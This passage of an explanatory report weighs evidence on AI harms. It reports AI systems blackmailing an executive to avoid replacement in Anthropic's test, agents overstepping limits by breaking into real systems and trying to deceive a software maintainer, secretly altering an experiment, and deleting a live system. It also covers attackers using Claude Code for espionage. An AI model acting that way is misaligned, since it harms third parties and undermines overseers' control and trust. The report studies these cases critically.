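The main criticism is that the set-up left the models few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Anthropic concedes that it forced a choice between failure and harm, and that mentioning the affair so close to the replacement plan may have prompted the models to use the affair. The 96% figure therefore shows that safety training did not prevent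 blackmail once the researchers had closed off the alternatives, but it is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

The models might also have treated the scenario as a story. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. Out of 500 runs, the model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% and that it was a test in 64.8%. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it called real but only 6.5% of those it called tests, the opposite of what one would expect from a model acting out a plot. However, these groups depend on what the model wrote rather than on random assignment, and Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

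Anthropic has since changed its training, and its *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in this test. Developers can apparently train a behaviour away once they know about it, though a perfect score on a published test is weak evidence about other situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched newer models from six developers for different failures. They found some, including secret changes to an experiment the agent objected to, but these too occurred in simulations chosen because they produced failures.

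### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI unintentionally got evidence from outside a simulation while comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for measuring how well agents can hack. Its staff ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. They had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents open internet access to download tools.

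AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not reliable, because most of the actions came from one line of activity by one agent. The runs were also not independent, since an agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used.

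According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task. Staff had misconfigured some prompts, which wrongly made the task seem impossible within its limits. But in some runs, agents overstepped those limits even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI does not know how far the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

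Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this one did not present the agents with a dilemma written so that harm was the way out. But the agents had already been told to hack, and going too far in a hacking exercise is a smaller departure than turning from office email to blackmail. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasises that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised. He says companies have a strong financial interest in stopping this but have not managed to. The two views are compatible, because AISI's decisions gave the agents the opportunity,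 but nobody at AISI decided that an agent should deceive a volunteer programmer.

### Are the tests too contrived to matter?

The best evidence that misbehaviour is not limited to artificial scenarios comes from incidents that nobody designed. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

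Anthropic later revised that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models in the incidents were reckless and that their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

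The review also supports the sceptics. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence, and it believes isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the incidents. If so, ordinary precautions would have been enough, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the same of the Hugging Face attack.

But contrived tests can underestimate misconduct as well as exaggerate it. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated and could not be solved by permitted means. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models took similar actions in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may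 be a poor guide to how they would behave on real systems.

### Does "goal" turn software into a person?

Summerfield and colleagues object to how researchers describe such behaviour. They compare work on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, observers took this as evidence of true language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that trainers had been prompting the animal without noticing. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange, and the evidence fitted the simpler explanation that he signed frantically because it brought treats. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers who study scheming to rule out simpler explanations too,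 by using control conditions and avoiding unwarranted talk of mental states. They say they are not dismissing the risk.

The criticism applies to parts of *Agentic Misalignment*, which infers "deliberate strategic reasoning" from what the models wrote. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July 2026 and admitted in a later review that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

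But the argument for separate treatment does not depend on this language. A "goal" can mean an outcome that a system's actions keep moving towards when circumstances change. Researchers can test for that by changing the circumstances, as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5. Similarly, AISI could count 19 actions without deciding what any agent wanted. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that avoids suggesting rebellion but still personifies the system.

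Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether a system "knowingly" causes harm, which cannot be determined by counting its actions. A framework that drops mental language will therefore have to put reckless agents and confused ones in the same category, at least until researchers find a better test of what a model knows than reading what it wrote.

### Why longer tasks matter

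People who worry about autonomous harm expect it to grow as agents become able to complete longer tasks. A person can check the result of a one-minute task before anything else happens, but an agent that works for a day can take many steps unseen. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a harmful step in each hour of work, its chance of taking at least one over 40 hours is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. If developers halved the hourly chance every time the length of tasks doubled, the chance per task would stay about the same. So for a given severity of harm, the risk per task rises only if the length of tasks agents can complete grows faster than the hourly chance of a harmful step falls.

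The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI agent's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the human working time required for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers estimate the time a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The curve is usually log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log t, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of e^(a/b). The agent may take much more or less time than a human on the same task.

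In July 2025 Summerfield and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every seven months. METR's chart later showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

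The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of ten hours might really be anything from about four to 23. The doubling time could also change if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not test. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

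Sceptics also doubt that the chart describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents inside those companies manage far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. METR's own update found weaknesses in models' judgement. When models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff found none of them useful.

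A computer can often check whether a hacking attempt has succeeded, so reinforcement learning can improve hacking skills quickly. Checking whether an action was authorised, or fair to the person it affected, is much harder. An agent's technical ability could therefore improve faster than its judgement about when to use it.

### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and sceptics argue that too many unproven steps separate such incidents from one. In autumn 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build AI too capable for people to control, or whether it is possible. He blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's negligence and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He also dismisses the idea that models will reach that level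 of capability by programming better versions of themselves.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this is already beginning. He cites a November METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, could be less than a year away. He thinks it would probably kill everyone if it came that fast.

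The study is evidence that self-improvement is more than a story, but it does not show that the acceleration will continue. Readers would need the analysis of possible bottlenecks to judge whether it will, and Anthropic redacted that analysis. Even very fast progress would not by itself show that people will lose control.

Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility of extinction seriously but insist that each step towards it needs its own argument. In their main sequence, a hazardous process has serious effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a disaster, and recovery fails, resulting in extinction or another permanent loss. Evidence for one step does not support the next. For example, an agent's attempt to deceive a programmer is almost no evidence about whether survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

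The sequence has six transitions. If each had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the chance of the whole path would be 0.5^6, or less than 2%. At 80% each, it would be about 26%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so a modest change in the guesses can make a long chain look negligible or alarming. The calculation also covers only one path. Sienicki and Sienicki describe another with no sudden disaster, in which people gradually hand over important decisions until they can no longer take them back.

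A harm framework can include tests of agents' conduct without settling this dispute. The tests are justified even if only the early steps happen, in which an agent does something nobody asked for and the effects reach real people. Anthropic's four incidents are examples of both steps. The later steps matter for deciding how much to give up for protection. Isolated test networks and live monitoring are worthwhile even if Newport is right, but the global shutdown that Krueger called for is much harder to justify unless the later steps are likely too.

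## Who caused the AI harms recorded so far?

Both sides of the argument appeal to past incidents. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the most comprehensive public collection of them, the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020. Members of the public and experts submit reports, which the Collaborative reviews. The reports come from the news media, academic papers and government investigations, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025).

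The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Incidents therefore include unproven accusations. Several reports can describe the same incident, and in March 2026 the database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that the database shares the biases of the press. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) adds that the database misses harms that don't occur as a single event, such as the energy AI consumes or the effect of AI companions on people's relationships.

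### Six ways AI systems lead to harm

Mia Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She looked for repeated patterns in how harm occurred across more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied in depth. Because those incidents were not a random sample, she then checked the patterns against 200 incidents drawn at random. Under CSET's rules, an event counts as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is linked to the damage. For example, if a child dials an expensive number at random on a phone that happens to have an AI assistant, the bill is not an AI harm.

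Hoffmann found six mechanisms of harm, and in three of them somebody intends the harm. In harm by design, the developer builds the system to do damage. Examples include "nudify" apps, weapons that an army may use lawfully, and shopping sites accused of rigging their search results to favour their own brands. In misuse, the user means harm but the developer does not. For example, antisemitic groups tagged pictures of portable ovens as "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so Google's image search showed those pictures to people who typed the phrase. The third mechanism is attacks on AI systems, which are cyberattacks that extract a system's data, corrupt its output or stop it working. Most recorded attacks were experiments that hurt nobody. In real incidents, attackers mainly wanted to get round a chatbot's safeguards, so the attack was often a step towards misuse.

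Nobody intends the harm in the other three. AI failures are errors, malfunctions and biased outputs. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive, but the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of the people in the programme, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to look.

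Human oversight fails when a person is supposed to catch the system's errors and does not. A testing organisation used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. That rate should have made staff doubt the software, but they still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The British government cancelled thousands of visas as a result.

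Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended in an unsuitable setting. Chicago police installed ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. Its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. This kind of harm is close to structural risk on a small scale.

In the random sample, AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, more than any other mechanism, and Hoffmann concludes that most incidents were unintentional. Part of that result comes from her treating incidents as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. In another 48 incidents, somebody clearly meant harm, but she could not tell whether it was the developer or the user because outsiders could not see which model was involved.

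These cases give little support to the claim that policy should concentrate on bad users. A ban on malicious use would not have prevented the harm in Arkansas. But most of the failures Hoffmann describes are not autonomous harm in any strong sense either, because the software was doing a job an organisation had given it, and doing it badly. In the database's wrongful arrests involving faulty facial recognition, of which there are at least eleven, police decided to rely on the match. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) similarly traces many privacy and ethical incidents to organisations' poor decisions and failures to comply with the law. On this evidence, people are usually responsible, but many are deployers who meant no harm.

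Hoffmann also found that harm was only weakly related to how capable the system was. Many of her cases involve simple, single-purpose software, which a rule aimed at the most powerful models would not cover. Her findings are a good reason not to neglect simple systems, but weak evidence about capable agents.

### Human or AI, intended or not

The MIT taxonomy records who or what caused a risk, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Researchers have used these three criteria to classify two very different collections, and it is easy to mistake figures about one for figures about the other.

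One collection consists of risks that people have written about, whether or not they have happened. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) took 1,612 risks from 65 existing taxonomies and coded each as its source had presented it. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) puts the total at 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks. The shares show what experts worry about. The other collection is the AI Incident Database, whose *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents. The table converts these counts into percentages.

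| | Risks named in documents (1,612) | Incidents that happened (988) |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by an AI system | 41% | 71% |
| Caused by humans | 39% | 28% |
| Other or unclear cause | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Other or unclear intent | 31% | 1% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Other or unclear timing | 25% | 1% |

The taxonomy counts "generating harmful content" as something the AI system does, so the 71% of incidents attributed to AI does not refute the view that people cause AI harm. Of the 988 incidents, 416 were coded as intentional, but only 289 were attributed to humans or to an unclear cause, so at least 127 must have been coded as both intentional and caused by AI. Many of these are probably deepfakes and scams, where a person wanted the harm and software produced the picture or the voice. Because the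 cause coding mostly records what carried out the harmful step, the intent coding is a better guide to misuse in the narrow sense. By that measure, the incidents divide fairly evenly.

Very few recorded incidents resemble the cases that worry people about autonomous AI. The taxonomy has a category for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, and 7% of the risks named in documents belong to it. The wider group that includes this category contains 261 incidents, and 253 of those involved systems that lacked the capability or robustness for their task. At most eight incidents, less than 1% of the total, could therefore involve misaligned goals or anything else in the group. This small number does not necessarily mean that the worry is exaggerated, because people write risk taxonomies partly to anticipate things that have not happened yet, and news reports rarely contain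 enough detail to distinguish a misaligned system from an unreliable one.

Misuse accounts for a larger share of incidents in newer data. Of the 1,498 incidents analysed in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), 567 (38%) fall under malicious actors, the largest group, compared with 29% of the 988 incidents. System failures follow with 314, then discrimination with 243 and misinformation with 196. The data come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, which codes the database's reports automatically. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, about half of them intentional and 2% from before deployment. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the intentional share and the share attributed to humans both rose every year between 2021 and 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

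Some of that rise may reflect press interest in deepfake stories. Some may also come from using a language model to classify the incidents. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that a Claude model first summarises an incident and assigns its cause, then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step. By his rough estimate, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

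The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On cause, intent and timing, every model agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. On severity, the experts' agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is very small, and even perfect agreement would show only that everyone applied the rule in the same way. The results would still be misleading if the rule attributed a fraudster's deepfake to the software.

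### What developers see of misuse

A developer can see what its customers type, but journalists usually cannot. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations included hacking, surveillance, influence campaigns, scams, biological misuse and weapons development. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they could not. Suspected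 affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic had documented the same pattern in a 2025 espionage campaign.

These reports are strong evidence that serious misuse happens, but they cannot show how common it is. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. It also sees only its own services, so a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home will not appear in its records. The account holder is not always the culprit, either. One attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks.

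Reports on misuse also reveal little about how agents behave for honest users. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, and it says Mythos's safeguards greatly limit what hackers can do with it. But Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's tests, even though its misuse record alone would make it look like one of Anthropic's safest products.

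### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

Companies disclosed several such cases in the summer of 2026. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report, summarises three of them:

- In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face.
- Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had broken into three organisations during testing. It later added a fourth incident.
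- In early August, Meta reported a similar case, in which a model found ways round another company's security.

The AI Security Institute's runs and the deletion of Summer Yue's emails in February belong with these. All are autonomous harm or near misses, although Veiga notes that some observers say people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

All of these except the email case happened during testing. Outsiders seldom learn about a test that goes wrong unless the company tells them, which may help explain why only 2% of the recorded incidents come from before deployment. A database of customer harms and press reports is poorly suited to finding misconduct inside a laboratory. However important these cases are, adding them wouldn't change the percentages much, because half a dozen entries among 1,600 come to less than 0.4%.

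### Did the forecast of December 2024 hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in WIRED that the harms of 2025 would come from what people did with AI. The incidents recorded that year broadly support their prediction. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 57% of incidents in 2025, compared with 35% of all the incidents it had collected at the time.

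The prediction was more accurate for criminals than for the careless users the article led with. Over-reliance on AI falls under human-computer interaction, which accounts for only 42 of the 1,498 incidents, although the 196 misinformation incidents may include some cases of lawyers using invented citations. Journalists may also have stopped reporting such cases once they became familiar. The evidence therefore supports the prediction most clearly if "misuse" means only deliberate misuse, but the article also included careless use.

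The record for 2026 is more mixed. Misuse continued, and it has done much more known damage than agents acting without permission. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records at an airline, while the agent incidents have caused little reported lasting harm. But AI "acting on its own" was breaking into real companies about a year and a half after the article appeared. The article's forecast was right for 2025, but it was an unreliable basis for deciding what to test in 2026.

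### Why counting incidents is not enough

Incident counts also treat very different harms as equal. COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. It scored more than 18,000 people in the two years that journalists examined, yet an incident count can give it the same weight as a single fake video. The tracker's severity ratings help only a little, because they just rank harms. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

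AI incident databases differ in what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. Some taxonomies classify incidents by cause and others by the harm done, so the same event can be labeled "misuse" in one and "privacy" in another. Causes are even harder to determine when AI agents are involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that existing reporting is insufficient for understanding what went wrong in these cases.

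Incident counts help least with rare disasters. Suppose that one in every thousand recorded incidents were a catastrophe. A collection of 1,498 incidents would still have about a 22% chance (0.999^1498) of containing none. The database gained 279 incidents in roughly the first nine months of 2025, and at that pace a catastrophe would occur about every three years on average, assuming that future incidents resemble past ones. The record contains no pandemic that someone started with AI's help and no permanent loss of control over an AI system, so it cannot show which is more likely.

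## How should attacks that people order and AI agents carry out be classed?

The MIT taxonomy distinguishes harms caused by humans from harms caused by AI systems, which is hard to do when a person orders an attack and an agent carries out most of it. The best-known case is an espionage campaign of September 2025, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002.

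### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

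Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the step from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials on sensitive systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

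Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders doubted parts of the account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. Responding to similar criticism, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had stepped in.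 A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also corrected the request rate from "thousands per second" to thousands of requests overall, often several per second.

The 80 to 90% figure depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, which would not capture work the group did outside Claude. Yet in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, said it looked like "a hybrid model" under human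 direction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, found the individual attacks trivial but was alarmed by how far the AI had coordinated them.

None of these critics suggests that Claude attacked anyone unasked, so the dispute over the percentage does not affect how to class the campaign. It was misuse in the narrow sense rather than autonomous harm because people wanted the break-ins, and it would still be misuse if Claude had done 99% of the work. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) call this division of labour "Human intent, AI execution".

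But a label that records only the intent leaves out what was new about the campaign. Guru and colleagues compared it with the other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 of these techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, yet GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100. Anthropic designed the score and gives extra points for agentic tools, so the score is not independent evidence of danger. Still, ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that links the stages of an attack and decides what to try next.

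By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the use of AI agents to carry out attacks had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A harm framework therefore needs to record who wanted the harm separately from how much of it the AI carried out. Some researchers would go further and leave out who wanted the harm.

### Ngo's case against separating misuse from misalignment

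In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He said that people currently use AI as a tool, but that misusing an agent will basically mean telling it to go and do something on its own. After that, a harmful agent will do much the same things whether someone sent it or it set out by itself. The two cases differ only in the first step, and Ngo doubted that this was the right basis for sorting threats.

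He then argued that the technical defences overlap. Monitoring what an AI does, to catch misalignment, takes many of the same tools as monitoring what users do with it, to catch misuse. Detecting deceptive alignment resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model, because in both cases certain inputs radically change the system's behaviour. Either a person or another AI system can also write a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to do something bad.

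Later work supports some of this. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against tampering, lists misaligned AI agents alongside terrorist organisations as possible attackers, although it says current models probably lack the ability. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) introduces a single test set for software that monitors computer-using agents. The software has to catch both harmful actions caused by instructions that an attacker planted in a web page and those caused by the agent's own faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore share Ngo's view of detection, but they still label the two causes separately.

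The overlap is also smaller than the shared vocabulary suggests. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access control against both misuse and misalignment. But access control against misuse limits who can use a dangerous model, while against misalignment it limits what the model itself can access, as an employer might with an untrusted employee. So a company could vet every customer and still give its agent far too many permissions.

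Ngo also argues that, for policy, the identity of the actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. He points out that the worst biological weapons have probably come from states, although people usually discuss terrorists building them with a freely available model. The threat from terrorists is a reason to keep such models closed. But a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases it, so open models might mainly help the defenders. Misalignment varies in the same way, since a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one running throughout a major military.

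The GTG-1002 case supports his point. Closing accounts may stop a lone criminal for a while, but a state can move to its own models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, was surprised that Chinese state hackers had used an American company's model at all, and wondered whether they wanted to be noticed. But a policy that depends on the actor requires investigators to identify the actor, and AI is making that harder. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a Russian-aligned espionage group, a lone hacktivist and two Chinese undergraduates, all doing work that would once have suggested a well-funded team.

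Ngo proposes replacing the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to take power by illegitimate means. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations are examples. He thinks defenders can mostly treat the problem the same way whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, even if nobody knows which. He would instead ask how large the coalition is. People who worry about small coalitions fear that AI will spread too widely, while those who worry about large ones fear that it will be too concentrated. Ngo hoped that a common term would keep AI safety from splitting into two political camps over this difference.

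The idea suits slow, mixed cases, such as a criminal group that leaves more and more decisions to its agents. Police could act before settling whether the people or the agents were leading. They would need to know eventually, because the threat of prison can deter only the human members, and arresting those members might leave the agents running. The idea also leaves out most of the harms on record, such as an agent deleting Summer Yue's emails or a teenager making a deepfake of a classmate, because nobody was trying to take power.

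The two kinds of attack also still differ after the first step, because a person who wants the harm keeps helping. GTG-1002's operators checked Claude's claims, discarded the false ones and approved each escalation. An agent acting alone would have had nobody to do this. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), expects malicious groups to launch swarms of agents on purpose and to equip them in ways that the accidental swarm in the Hugging Face attack was not. Ngo's claim will become more accurate as agents need less help, so it is better read as a forecast than as a description of current attacks.

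### One intrusion with three beginnings

Suppose that a company stores medical records for clinics, and that an AI agent breaks into its database and copies 10,000 of them. There are three ways this might have started:

- A criminal ordered the agent to steal the records.
- A clinic manager needed her own patients' records by Friday. She told the agent to get them "whatever it takes" and gave no thought to what that might include.
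- The manager asked only for a comparison of storage prices. The agent broke in because the company's files would show what other clinics paid.

All three have at least rough real-world counterparts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code for large-scale extortion. The Morris worm of 1988 is an example of a careless launch. A graduate student released a self-copying program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it overwhelm about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. A Cornell commission concluded that he probably had not intended chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

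For the third, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that also did something nobody had asked for, though it did not break into anything. Its task in December 2025 was a routine bug fix, but it chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

The table shows how far five common responses would help in each version of the medical records case.

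| Response | Criminal's order | Careless instruction | No instruction to break in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the user's account | Stops the criminal until he finds another account or model | Stops a customer whom a warning might have stopped | Ends one run but leaves the fault in every other customer's agent |
| Prosecute the user | Suitable, if police can reach him | Possible where the law punishes recklessness | No basis, since she asked for nothing wrong |
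| Monitor the agent | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the monitor watches actions as well as requests |
| Retrain the model | Helps partly, since he can lie about his purpose | Helps, if the agent learns to ask before going further | The main remedy |
| Patch the database | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Patching works equally well in every case because the weakness in the database is the same whoever exploits it. Monitoring works almost as well, but only if it covers what the agent does. A filter that screens requests might catch the criminal, but it would have no reason to block a request to compare prices.

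The other three responses try to prevent the next intrusion, so they depend on what caused this one. Suppose the model breaks in somewhere unasked once in every million tasks, and customers give it two million tasks a day. That makes two intrusions a day on average. Closing the two customers' accounts would achieve almost nothing, because the next day's intrusions would come from other customers' tasks, and those customers would have done nothing wrong either. But if one criminal ordered half of all the intrusions that people order, closing his account would halve them until he came back.

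A ban affects one customer, whereas retraining or withdrawing a model affects everyone who uses it. A developer who mistakes the third case for the first will ban an innocent clinic manager and leave a faulty agent in service. The opposite mistake would lead the developer to withdraw a useful model because one customer lied to it.

The careless instruction is the hardest to classify. "Whatever it takes" does not literally exclude a break-in, but hardly anyone who says it to an assistant means to permit one. If the manager knew that the agent sometimes broke into systems and gave the order anyway, she knowingly accepted the harm, and the case is misuse in the narrow sense. If she had no idea, it is autonomous harm, although she could have prevented it with a clearer instruction. Both the agent's training and the wording of the request are worth fixing.

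### Did the people who started the system want the outcome?

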